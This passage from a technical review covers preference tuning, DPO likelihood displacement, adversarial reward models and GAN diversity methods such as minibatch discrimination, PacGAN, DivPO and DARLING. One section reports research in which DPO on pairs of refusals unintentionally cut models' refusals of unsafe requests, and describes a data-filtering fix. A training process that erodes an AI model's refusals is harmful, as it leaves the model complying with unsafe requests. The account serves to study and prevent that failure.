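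Both networks start from Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, and train with PPO in alternating blocks of five updates. The method combines several of the remedies above: optimistic gradient steps, a KL penalty and an entropy bonus for both players. The reward model also trains on errors from earlier versions of the generator to avoid forgetting them.

As a test, each reward model guided a separate model, GPT-OSS-20B, through three sets of problems. The last row gives the results for a reward model trained without an adversary, on data from a search over possible solutions.

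| Reward model | MATH | JEEBench | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full adversarial method | 91.0% | 73.0% | 90.0% |
| Without the entropy bonus | 86.4% | 69.4% | 85.5% |
| Without optimistic steps | 84.6% | 67.9% | 83.7% |
| Without either | 83.6% | 67.2% | 82.8% |
| ReST-MCTS, no adversary | 91.0% | 68.3% | 84.7% |

Without optimistic steps, the adversarial reward model did worse than ReST-MCTS on all three sets. The adversary therefore helped only when the training method accounted for the game between the generator and the reward model. Larger networks also helped, and enlarging the generator raised accuracy more than enlarging the reward model did.

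Juneja and colleagues also give a proof of fast convergence to a unique equilibrium, but one step is weak. They argue that convergence follows because the penalties make each player's payoff strongly concave in its own policy. That is enough in a zero-sum game, where the players' influences on each other cancel, but their game is not zero-sum, since both players lose when the generator writes a correct step and the reward model rejects it. For example, suppose both players of the xy game want xy to be high, and each has a penalty of weight τ. Each payoff is strongly concave in the player's own number, but if τ is below 1, the players drive each other away from zero without limit. The proof therefore requires penalties that are strong compared with the players' influence on each other. Juneja and colleagues say that they do not claim to find the equilibrium in practice, so the case for their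 method depends on the measured accuracy.

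## Likelihood as a measure of quality

Researchers usually score a model that imitates data by its log-likelihood, the log-probability it assigns to examples outside its training set. They cannot compute this for an ordinary GAN but can for a language model, so they may be tempted to treat it as a measure of quality.

### High likelihood with bad samples, and the reverse

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, showed that likelihood and the look of the samples are largely independent for data as complex as images. Take a model p with excellent log-likelihood and a model q that produces only noise, and draw each sample from p with a probability of 1 per cent and from q otherwise:

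m(x) = 0.01 · p(x) + 0.99 · q(x)

Of every hundred samples, 99 are noise. But m(x) is never smaller than 0.01 · p(x), so

log m(x) ≥ log p(x) − log 100

The mixture loses at most log 100, or about 4.61 nats, per image. (A nat is the unit of log-probability when the logarithm is natural.) Even for 32-by-32-pixel images, two models' log-likelihoods can differ by thousands of nats, so nobody would notice a loss of 4.61.

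It is just as easy to build a model with convincing samples and a low likelihood. A lookup table that returns stored training images with a little noise produces convincing samples but gives almost no probability to a new image. Replacing q in the mixture with this table produces a model with both convincing samples and a high likelihood.

For GANs, researchers had to estimate the likelihood from a smoothed density fitted to generated samples. Theis and colleagues compared such estimates for handwritten digits. A GAN scored 225 nats, real digits scored 243, and k-means, a simple clustering method, scored 313. Because k-means scored higher than the real data, researchers cannot use this measure to rank generative models. Image researchers still treat likelihood and visual quality as separate goals. For instance, Shen, Gan and Ling (2025) optimise likelihood in *Information Theoretic Learning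 for Diffusion Models with Warm Start*, and say that most earlier work emphasised visual quality.

### The same calculation for text

The argument requires only that outputs be long, so it also applies to text. Over a response of 500 tokens, a loss of 4.61 nats comes to about 0.009 nats per token, which raises perplexity by less than 1 per cent. A model that answers 99 requests out of 100 with random tokens could therefore have almost the same perplexity as an excellent one.

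Nearly all of the loss falls on the first token. Suppose p gives each token of a good answer a probability of about 13.5 per cent, and q picks at random from 50,000 tokens. After one sensible token, the probability that the text comes from p has risen from 1 to 98.6 per cent, so the mixture predicts the rest almost as well as p does. It would therefore continue someone else's text well, even though it would be useless for writing text from scratch. Theis and colleagues make the same point about images. The mixture could still fill in missing pixels or classify a picture, so the right measure depends on what the model is for.

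Average likelihood also detects mode collapse poorly. Suppose half of the good answers to a request take one approach and half take another, but a model takes the second approach only 0.5 per cent of the time. Its average log-likelihood is 1.96 nats per answer below the best possible value, or 0.004 nats per token over 500 tokens. This gap is tiny compared with the ordinary variation between texts, and forward KL becomes infinite only if the second approach disappears completely.

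### Likelihood displacement

Supervised training at least raises the likelihood of its examples. DPO may not, because its loss depends only on how the preferred response has changed relative to the rejected one. Suppose the reference model gives both responses a log-probability of −100, and training at β = 0.1 lowers both:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the preferred response | −100 | −110 |
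| Log-probability of the rejected response | −100 | −130 |
| Gap in implicit reward | 0 | 2 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.127 |

The loss has fallen by more than 80 per cent, but the preferred response is now about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times less likely. The loss would be the same if the preferred response's log-probability had risen to −90 and the rejected one's had fallen to −110.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, called this fall in the probability of preferred responses "likelihood displacement". *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an example in which GPT-2 Medium was trained on 100 preference pairs. Between the first pass over the data and the thousandth, the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3, and that of the rejected responses fell from −258.9 to −436.9. A thousand passes is far more than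 normal, but displacement also occurs in ordinary runs, and in models that process images as well as text. *ACPO* (2026) reports that when one such model was trained with DPO, the implicit reward of the preferred responses rose at first, then declined markedly after step 1,000.

### Where the probability goes

Probabilities sum to one, so if both responses become less likely, others must become more likely. Razin and colleagues studied this in a simple setting. They asked models whether they agreed with a statement and trained them on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. Before DPO, each model had one pass of supervised training on the preferred answers. The table gives the preferred token's probability at the start and at its lowest point during DPO, averaged over ten prompts.

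| Model | Preference | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | other forms of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Yes, other forms of No |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | Yes, Yeah, other forms of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | other forms of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never, other forms of Sure |

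Some of these shifts are harmless, such as the one from "Yes" to "yes" with a space in front. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The catastrophic cases in the table are those where the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings.

This happens because of how a language model scores its next token. The model summarises the text so far in a hidden vector, and each token in the vocabulary has its own vector. A token's score is the dot product of the two, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. To make the model prefer "No" to "Never", DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of No's vector minus Never's. This subtraction cancels whatever the two words have in common, such as being negative.

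An invented example with two-number vectors shows the effect. Let the first number stand for negation and the second for emphasis, with No = (1, 1), Never = (1, 2) and Yes = (−1, 0). No minus Never is (0, −1), so training only moves the hidden vector towards less emphasis. If the vector starts at (2, −2), the probabilities develop like this:

| Hidden vector | No | Never | Yes | Odds of No to Never |
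|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −2) | 79% | 11% | 11% | 7 to 1 |
| (2, −4) | 50% | 1% | 50% | 55 to 1 |
| (2, −6) | 12% | 0.03% | 88% | 403 to 1 |

The model learns the preference better with every step and ends up answering "Yes". Real training also adjusts the tokens' vectors, which helps "No", so whether displacement occurs depends on which effect is stronger.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes another possibility, in which both responses in a training pair become less likely and probability concentrates on outputs the model was already confident about. This would also make the model's outputs less varied.

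### Similar pairs and lost refusals

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES, for centred hidden embedding similarity. Add up the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of the preferred response to get S₊, and do the same for the rejected response to get S₋. Then

CHES = S₊ · S₋ − ‖S₊‖²

A higher CHES score means that the model represents the two responses in a pair more similarly. The score was tested by training on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of its range. The preferred responses' log-probability fell more in sets with higher scores and rose in the sets with the lowest scores. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

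They then applied DPO to a task where displacement could do harm. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two responses to every prompt in a set of unsafe requests, and a judge model marked refusals as preferred. Both models already refused most requests, so for more than 70 per cent of the prompts both responses were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. Training on these pairs was meant only to make the models refuse, but it reduced refusals from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama. As with "No" and "Never", training the models to prefer one refusal over another moved probability to compliant responses.

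The remedy was to train on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well, but the rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding a supervised term that directly raises the preferred response's probability also prevented the fall, but it raised refusals less than filtering did. DPO on responses from a varied set of other models caused no displacement, so the problem came from the pairs rather than from refusal training itself. These results come from small models from 2024, but *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls displacement a critical issue.

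### What the loss leaves open

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) derives a condition for when one DPO step raises a response's probability. The probability rises if the response wins a larger share of its comparisons in the data than the model's implicit rewards predict, and falls if it wins a smaller share. At the start of training, every implicit reward is zero, so the model predicts that each response will win 50 per cent of its comparisons. A response that appears once and wins has won 100 per cent, so its probability should rise.

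When Kim and colleagues took one step on a single pair, the winning response became more likely. When they took one step on a whole dataset, many of the winning responses became less likely. The condition accounts only for a response's own comparisons, but in a language model every pair changes weights that all responses share. Kim and colleagues attribute the discrepancy partly to pairs with related meanings, whose updates affect one another. Displacement can also happen without other pairs, since one prompt was enough in the experiments with "Yes" and "No". However, those experiments followed a whole training run, while Kim and colleagues looked at the first step.

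The DPO loss allows displacement even when training is perfect. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proved that two objectives lead to this same loss. One is the usual RLHF objective, whose KL penalty covers every possible response. The other has a penalty that covers only the responses in the dataset.

The difference matters because a single response's contribution to the penalty is lowest when its probability falls. If training multiplies a response's probability by u, the response contributes π_ref(y) · u log u to the KL divergence, which is lowest at u = 1/e, or about 0.37. When the sum runs over all responses, the factors u must average 1 under the reference model, and the total is smallest when nothing changes. That constraint doesn't apply to a sum over only two responses, so lowering both probabilities can reduce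 the penalty. Pipano and colleagues showed that in this case both the preferred and the rejected response end up with at most 37 per cent of their original probability, provided that some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. This condition is mild because the dataset contains only a handful of the practically unlimited possible responses.

Their solution, SquaredPO, replaces u log u with (log u)²/2, which has its minimum at u = 1. They proved that a minimum at u = 1 or above is necessary to rule out displacement, but not that it is sufficient. In practice, preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first pass over the data, 99.63 per cent kept losing probability in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.21 per cent under SquaredPO.

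*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) takes a more direct approach, adding a term that keeps the combined probability of the two responses from changing. In the example above, that total falls by a factor of more than 10,000, so the term would penalise the drop heavily.

### Likelihood and win rate

A higher likelihood for preferred responses does not always make a model better, so preventing displacement may not improve it. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested this on Cohere's Command R models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They trained with DPO and two related losses, at six regularisation settings each, and used a reward model to estimate how often the trained models would beat GPT-3.5-Turbo. Estimated win rates were highest for models that gave the preferred responses a middling likelihood.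 A wide gap in likelihood between preferred and rejected responses did not raise win rates.

Models that assigned a lower likelihood to the preferred responses produced more varied text but were worse at recalling facts. Variety here means the number of distinct word sequences across answers to different prompts, so even nonsense can count. This result is therefore compatible with the finding of Karouzos and colleagues that DPO can make answers to the same prompt more alike in meaning.

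Shi and colleagues looked for signs that the likelihood had fallen too far, and found two in the model's next-token probabilities:

- The entropy of the ten likeliest tokens stops rising and starts to fall. At first, the tokens of the preferred response lose their lead over sensible alternatives, and entropy rises. When it falls again, the model has begun to concentrate on other tokens. With DPO, this turning point often coincided with the peak in win rate.
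- The ten likeliest tokens lose probability as a group. Sampling then picks more tokens from outside the group, and the model may, for example, switch languages in the middle of a text.

Both signs give some information about where the probability is going, which the likelihood of the preferred response cannot provide.

*DPO-Shift* makes it possible to see what happens when likelihood recovers. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor f just below 1:

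L = −log σ( r(preferred) − f · r(rejected) )

In the example with log-probabilities of −110 and −130, the implicit rewards are −1 and −3. The gap is 2 under DPO, 1.7 with f = 0.9 and 0.5 with f = 0.5, so with a smaller f, lowering the probability of both responses improves the loss less. Yang and colleagues also found that in 71.4 per cent of test pairs, the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities pointed in broadly the same direction, so lowering the probability of the rejected response tends to lower that of the preferred one too. However, a smaller f makes the model worse at separating preferred from rejected responses. When f was raised to 1.05, the model soon wrote unreadable text.

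With f = 0.95, perplexity on preferred test responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 under DPO. This difference of 1.4 nats per token is more than 150 times the loss in the noise mixture, yet answer quality hardly changed. On MT-Bench, which scores conversation out of 10, Llama 3-8B scored 6.44 with f = 0.95 and 6.51 with DPO, while Qwen 2-7B scored 6.88 with both. Some other settings did better, but only 7 of 16 variants beat DPO for Llama and 3 of 16 for Qwen, which is weak evidence of an improvement. DPO-Shift won more clearly when a judge model compared answers directly, but that judge also rewarded closeness to the dataset's own answer.

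Displacement is easier to link to lower quality in long training runs. Pipano and colleagues tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise forum posts, and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those from before tuning:

| Passes over the data | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

After one pass, DPO had already made many preferred responses less likely, but the summaries were no worse, and DPO and SquaredPO scored about the same on two chat benchmarks. Further passes damaged the quality of DPO's responses. SquaredPO avoided this damage, but its win rates were so close to 50 per cent that it barely improved on the starting model.

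### Loss and ranking accuracy as predictors

Developers usually have to choose among several DPO runs, and comparing their loss on held-out pairs takes the least compute. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, tested this method on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, varying the learning rate and β. The choice of run matters a great deal. At 4 billion parameters, the best run would beat the worst in an estimated 84.5 per cent of comparisons, and the worst runs were weaker than the model before DPO.

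Held-out loss predicted benchmark scores poorly. Its rank correlation with the combined score on four chat benchmarks was 0.18 over all sizes, and with the score on seven tests of knowledge and skills it was 0.10. Mahadik and colleagues also measured how far the run with the lowest loss fell short of the best run in quality, on a scale from 0 for the best run to 1 for the worst. The average was 0.62 on the chat benchmarks.

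Part of the problem is that DPO losses at different values of β are not comparable. If a policy has widened the log-probability gap between two responses by 20, its loss is 0.127 at β = 0.1 and 0.598 at β = 0.01. But even among runs with the same β, the rank correlation between loss and overall quality ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, depending on β and the model's size.

The most striking result, that the smallest model's lowest-loss run was its worst at chat, is less reliable than the rest because the two judge models disagreed about how to rank that model's runs. They agreed closely on the larger models. Each setting also had only one training run, so chance differences between runs may account for some of the low correlations. The practical alternative to using loss was to test partly trained models. After about 30 per cent of training, the ranking on all benchmarks had a correlation of 0.63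 to 0.90 with the final ranking.

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher implicit reward. It has the same weakness as the loss, because it also depends only on the difference between the two rewards. In the over-optimisation experiments of Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, it had almost no relation to the quality of summaries from DPO-trained models. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO settings for a customer service agent. In that comparison, whether the preferred response's own implicit reward stayed positive was a better criterion than ranking accuracy or the size of the gap between the two rewards. A positive reward means that the response is still at least as likely as before training.

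### When displacement is harmless

That criterion would reject many good chat models, in which preferred responses have lost probability without visible harm. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless in that setting.

A fall of 10 nats can also reflect a small change in the model. Over a response of 200 tokens, it makes each token about 5 per cent less likely on average, and the reason may simply be that the model now favours a different wording of the same answer.

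An optimal policy can also lower the probability of a preferred response. Suppose the reference model gives three responses equal probability, and their rewards are 1, 0 and 2. At β = 1, the optimal probabilities are 24, 9 and 67 per cent. The first response beats the second in most comparisons, but its probability still falls from 33 to 24 per cent because the third has a higher reward. If the preferred responses in a dataset come from a weaker model, a good policy should make them less likely.

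In RLHF, the reward model scores the third response, so the shift in probability is based on at least an estimate of that response's quality. If a DPO dataset compares only the first two, whether the third gains probability depends on how the model's weights connect it to the other two. The same process that moves probability from "Yes" to "yes" can move it from "No" to "Yes".

The objection is therefore strongest where most of the alternatives are acceptable. An open-ended request has many good answers, so probability lost by one can easily go to another. A tool call or a factual question may have only one right answer, and the main alternative to refusing is complying, so in these cases the lost probability is more likely to go to a bad response. This would explain why lower likelihood was associated with better chat results up to a point but with worse factual recall, and why the agent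 needed its preferred responses to stay likely.

The warning of Theis and colleagues thus applies to language models as well as image models, even when the likelihood can be computed exactly. Displacement is an additional problem that their argument does not cover. Their noise mixture assigns a high likelihood to good examples despite producing bad samples, and maximum-likelihood training raises that likelihood. DPO's loss can lower the likelihood of preferred answers, and the loss and the likelihood do not indicate whether better or worse answers have replaced them. Finding out requires sampling from the model and judging its answers.

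## Judging samples one at a time or in sets

A judge that scores responses one at a time gives the same mean score to one excellent answer repeated 100 times as to 100 different answers of equal quality. A more accurate judge would not detect the repetition either, because nothing in a single response indicates how many others are like it.

The mean score E_π[r(y)] is the sum of π(y) · r(y) over all responses, so it stays the same when probability moves between two responses with equal scores. A fixed judge therefore has to score two or more samples together to detect repetition. For example, the chance that two independent samples match is the sum of π(y)², which is 1 for a model that always gives the same answer and 1/100 for a model that gives 100 answers with equal probability.

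An ordinary GAN discriminator also scores samples one at a time. Retraining lowers its score for outputs that have become too common, but in the ring of Gaussians experiment this only moved the generator from one cluster to the next.

### Discriminators that compare samples

*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) explains why a discriminator that judges samples one at a time cannot spread them out. Its gradients can push many similar samples in the same direction, and once they are identical, they all receive the same gradient and move together.

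Their remedy, minibatch discrimination, gives the discriminator information about the rest of the batch. A layer of the network turns each sample x_i into several short vectors, M_i,1 to M_i,B, and for each b it computes

o_b(x_i) = Σ_j exp(−‖M_i,b − M_j,b‖₁)

The sum runs over the batch, and the norm adds up absolute differences. Each term is 1 for identical samples and close to 0 for very different ones, so every o_b is 64 in a batch of 64 copies of one image and close to 1 in a batch of 64 very different images. The discriminator still judges each image separately, but it can now reject a realistic image because the batch contains too many like it.

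*PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) introduced a simpler way to judge samples in sets. It joins m samples, either all real or all generated, into a pack that the discriminator classifies as a whole. Only the discriminator's input layer grows. Suppose half of the real digits are 1s and half are 7s, and the generator draws only 1s. A single 1 is twice as likely to come from the generator as from the data, but a pack of four 1s is 16 times as likely.

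Lin and colleagues illustrate the theory with real data spread evenly between 0 and 1. One generator produces nothing below 0.2 and spreads its samples evenly over the rest. Another covers the whole range but puts 30 per cent of its samples in the lower half and 70 per cent in the upper. On single samples, both have a total variation distance of 0.2 from the data. (This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.) Packing separates them:

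| Samples per pack | Distance, generator with a gap | Distance, uneven generator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

Packing leaves the GAN's optimum unchanged, but real generators don't reach that optimum, and packing raises the loss most for generators that miss part of the data distribution.

Lin and colleagues tested packing on the stacked digits, which have 1,000 combinations for the generator to find. The first column shows results for DCGAN, a standard image GAN, at its usual size. The other two show results with tiny discriminators, as Metz and colleagues used in their unrolling experiments.

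| Method | Usual size | Discriminator a quarter of generator's size | Discriminator half of generator's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 79 | 79 | 488 |
| Minibatch discrimination | 25 | 264 | 837 |
| Packs of 2 | 1,000 | 485 | 841 |
| Packs of 3 | 1,000 | 601 | 867 |
| Packs of 4 | 1,000 | 667 | 820 |

With a discriminator of the usual size, packing led the generator to produce every combination in all ten runs, although packs of four added only 0.3 per cent to the discriminator's weights. Minibatch discrimination needed eleven times as many weights as the plain discriminator but did worse, apparently because training was unstable. Packing helped less with the tiny discriminators, some of which had fewer than 1,000 weights.

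### Counting duplicates

Most datasets have no list of modes to check samples against. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, instead used the birthday paradox to estimate how varied the generated images were. They drew a batch of images, had a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked by eye whether any pair showed the same image. They repeated this with more batches.

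If a generator produces N images with equal probability, a batch of s contains a duplicate with a probability of about

1 − exp(−s²/(2N))

With 365 birthdays and 23 people, this gives a 52 per cent chance of a shared birthday. For a DCGAN trained on celebrity faces, about 400 images were enough for an even chance of a duplicate. Solving for N gives 400²/(2 log 2), or about 115,000 different faces. Arora and Zhang used the rougher estimate s², or 160,000. Both figures are below the 200,000 photographs in the training set. The duplicated faces did not match their nearest training photographs, so the generator had not simply memorised the data. In a GAN trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object, 50 images of cars were enough for an even chance of a duplicate, which implies only about 1,800 different cars.

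The estimate assumes that all images are equally likely. If one image makes up 10 per cent of the output and the rest never repeat, a batch of 20 still contains a duplicate 61 per cent of the time. The test therefore measures how concentrated the output is rather than the number of distinct images, much like the collision probability that Skobelev and colleagues used for language models. It also requires sharp images, because people cannot tell whether two blurry faces are the same.

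Lin and colleagues used this test to evaluate packing. With their smallest discriminator for faces, every batch of 1,024 images from the ordinary GAN contained a near-duplicate. Packing images in pairs reduced this to a third of batches.

### FID, precision and recall

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares whole sets automatically. It passes real and generated images through Inception, an image classifier, and takes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the resulting features for each set:

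FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2))

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Missing modes raise FID, but so do other faults, and the score does not show which fault is present. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. If the data have a standard deviation of 2 and the means agree, models with standard deviations of 1 and 3 both score 1, although the first varies too little and the second too much.

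In *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018) compared two GANs trained on handwritten digits that had similar FIDs, 32 and 29, but different faults. The first drew realistic digits but left some out, and the second seemed to cover all ten but drew them badly. *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (2019) gives the example of a set of sharp faces that are all male and a set of blurry faces of both sexes, which could have equal FIDs.

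Sajjadi and colleagues split the score in two. Precision is roughly the share of the model's output that the data could have produced, and recall is the share of the data that the model could have produced. Formally, a model Q has precision α at recall β with respect to data P if some common part μ satisfies

P = β · μ + (1 − β) · ν_P and Q = α · μ + (1 − α) · ν_Q

Here μ, ν_P and ν_Q are probability distributions, where ν_P is what the model misses and ν_Q is what it adds. A model that generates only five of ten equally common digits, but generates those perfectly, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. When the model generates every mode but in the wrong proportions, the definition gives a curve of precision and recall pairs. If the data are half 1s and half 7s and the model generates 90 per cent 1s, it has a precision of 1 at a recall of 0.56, or a recall of 1 at a precision of 0.2.

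Sajjadi and colleagues tested their precision and recall measure using five classes of photographs as the data and sets covering one to ten classes in place of generator output. The sets with four and six classes had similar FIDs, but the four-class set lost recall and the six-class set lost precision. In practice the method sorts feature vectors into 20 clusters and compares the counts, which introduces some error. The method in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) avoids the clustering, and in a simulation with known modes its recall equalled the share of modes covered.

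Recall is harder to interpret after preference fine-tuning because there is no dataset that the model should match. Recall measured against the base model also falls when tuning removes bad answers. Karouzos and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing only the correct answers.

### Choosing preference pairs for difference

This lesson from GANs applies to preference fine-tuning with little change, because the argument about mean scores holds for any judge that scores samples one at a time, whether the samples are text or images and whether the judge is fixed or still learning. Judging responses in sets matters more when the reward model is frozen. It is also cheaper than updating the reward model, because a program can compare two responses without new human labels.

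*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes only which pairs of responses DPO trains on. The model writes a pool of responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. Standard practice pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest. The paper's method, DivPO, uses a margin ρ, which is a percentage of the range of scores. The preferred response is the most unusual one within ρ of the top score, and the rejected response is the most typical one within ρ of the bottom score. If scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30 per cent, the preferred response is the most unusual one that scores at least 7, and the rejected response is the most typical one that scores at most 3. Setting ρ to zero gives the standard pairs.

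A response can count as unusual because it has a low probability under the model, because its words are rare in the pool, or because another language model picks it as the most different. In related work, *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) keeps the pairs but gives more weight to responses that deviate from others to the same prompt.

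In one test, Lanchantin and colleagues asked models 10,000 times to invent a person with a first name, a birthplace and an occupation. Every answer in the right format counted as equally good, so the two answers in a training pair differed only in how common their details were. The DivPO rows use word frequency to measure this. The last column shows the number of different values divided by the number of valid answers, averaged over the three details.

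| Model | Valid answers | Different values per valid answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.5% | 24.1% |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 99.3% | 20.4% |
| DPO, new pairs during training | 99.99% | 8.5% |
| DivPO, fixed pairs | 98.7% | 45.0% |
| DivPO, new pairs during training | 99.8% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 1.2% |

The starting model's figure overstates its variety relative to the others, because it gave fewer than half as many valid answers and new names become rarer as a list grows. It produced about 1,390 different first names, while DPO with fixed pairs produced about 2,280, so the table does not establish that DPO with fixed pairs reduced variety. Training with new pairs clearly did, since that model produced only about 1,160 names from more than twice as many valid answers as the starting model. DivPO clearly increased variety, with about 5,200 names in its best run. GPT-4o produced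 about 255.

DivPO's diversity gain shrank in story writing. When models listed five keywords for a story title, DivPO at ρ = 30 per cent produced 74.6 per cent more distinct words than DPO, but its reward was 6.4 per cent lower. The untuned model then wrote full stories from these keywords. The stories from DivPO's keywords contained only 15 per cent more distinct words than those from DPO's, and their reward was slightly below that of the untuned model's own stories.

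### Multiplying quality by difference

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, put the comparison into the reward itself. Their method, DARLING, samples a group of responses, and a trained classifier decides which of them have the same meaning. Each response's diversity is the share of the other responses that differ from it, and its reward is

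reward = quality × diversity

If seven of eight equally good responses share an idea, each of the seven receives one seventh of its quality score, and the eighth receives its full score. An excellent answer repeated 100 times receives a mean reward of zero.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on real chat requests and compared DARLING with GRPO, which uses the quality score alone, and with DivPO. Win rates come from AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers.

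| Method | Win rate | Distinct answers | Distinct four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.9% | 5.28 | 93.9% |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 | 92.8% |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 | 94.1% |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 | 96.0% |

DARLING had both the highest win rate and the most distinct answers. However, the count of distinct answers is not an independent test, because the benchmark's classifier and DARLING's own learned from the same human annotations. The win rate has no such link. Part of the gain in variety also depends on omitting a step from GRPO, which usually divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group and so magnifies noise when all the responses score about the same. With that step included, DARLING produced only 3.35 distinct answers. Removing it from plain GRPO raised the count only from 2.08 to 2.28, so the diversity term is still necessary.

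Multiplying quality by diversity works well when a bad answer has a quality of zero, as with an automatic check. But a learned reward model can give a wrong answer partial credit. If seven of eight responses name Paris as the capital of France and one names Lyon, each Paris response keeps one seventh of its score while the Lyon response keeps all of its score. Lyon then scores higher if its quality is more than one seventh of Paris's. Negative scores are worse, because multiplying them by a small diversity brings them closer to zero, which rewards repetition.

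### Distribution terms in image tuning

A method from October 2026 adds terms of this kind to the tuning of diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, maximise

E_p[r(x)] − λ · R(p) − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

where p is the tuned model's distribution, and R(p) depends on all of its output together. They differentiate R with respect to the probability of each image, and the negative of that derivative becomes a bonus for the image. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then use the bonus as part of the reward.

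Their main choice for R is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions that one can compute from distances between samples. It leads to

bonus(x) = average distance to the tuned model's images − average distance to the original model's images

Suppose the original model's images lie at two points on a line, half at 0 and half at 10, and the tuned model produces only images at 0. An image at 0 gets a bonus of 0 − 5 = −5, and an image at 10 gets 10 − 5 = 5. If the tuned model instead produces half its images at each point, both bonuses are zero. So an image's bonus falls as the tuned model produces that image more often, as a discriminator's score does, but this method doesn't require training a second network.

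Another version uses the Fréchet distance between feature distributions, and a third uses DreamSim, a measure of how different two images look to people. Passaro and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to follow prompts about objects and their positions. They compared models at the same reward, 0.96, so that a method could not keep its variety merely by learning less.

| Method | FID from original model | DreamSim diversity |
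|---|---|---|
| KL penalty alone | 119.9 | 0.174 |
| With MMD | 110.8 | 0.196 |
| With Fréchet distance | 112.0 | 0.193 |
| With DreamSim | 114.5 | 0.225 |

The original model's diversity was 0.302, so even the best version kept only about three quarters of it. The extra terms made each training step 3 to 9 per cent longer. The MMD and Fréchet versions also pull the model back towards its original output, including any biases. The DreamSim version only pushes images apart, which probably explains why it gained the most diversity and had the highest FID of the three.

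### Scores that look healthy during collapse

Like the reward, KL divergence and judge scores can look good while a model loses variety. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, but not whether its responses have become less varied. If the reference model gives its most common answer 30 per cent of the time, a policy that always gives that answer has a KL divergence of only log(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats. A slight change of style can produce a much larger divergence, since 0.05 nats per token adds up to 25 over 500 tokens. A judge that compares one response from each of two models can't detect repetition, so it will pick an excellent answer even if the model gives the same one every time.

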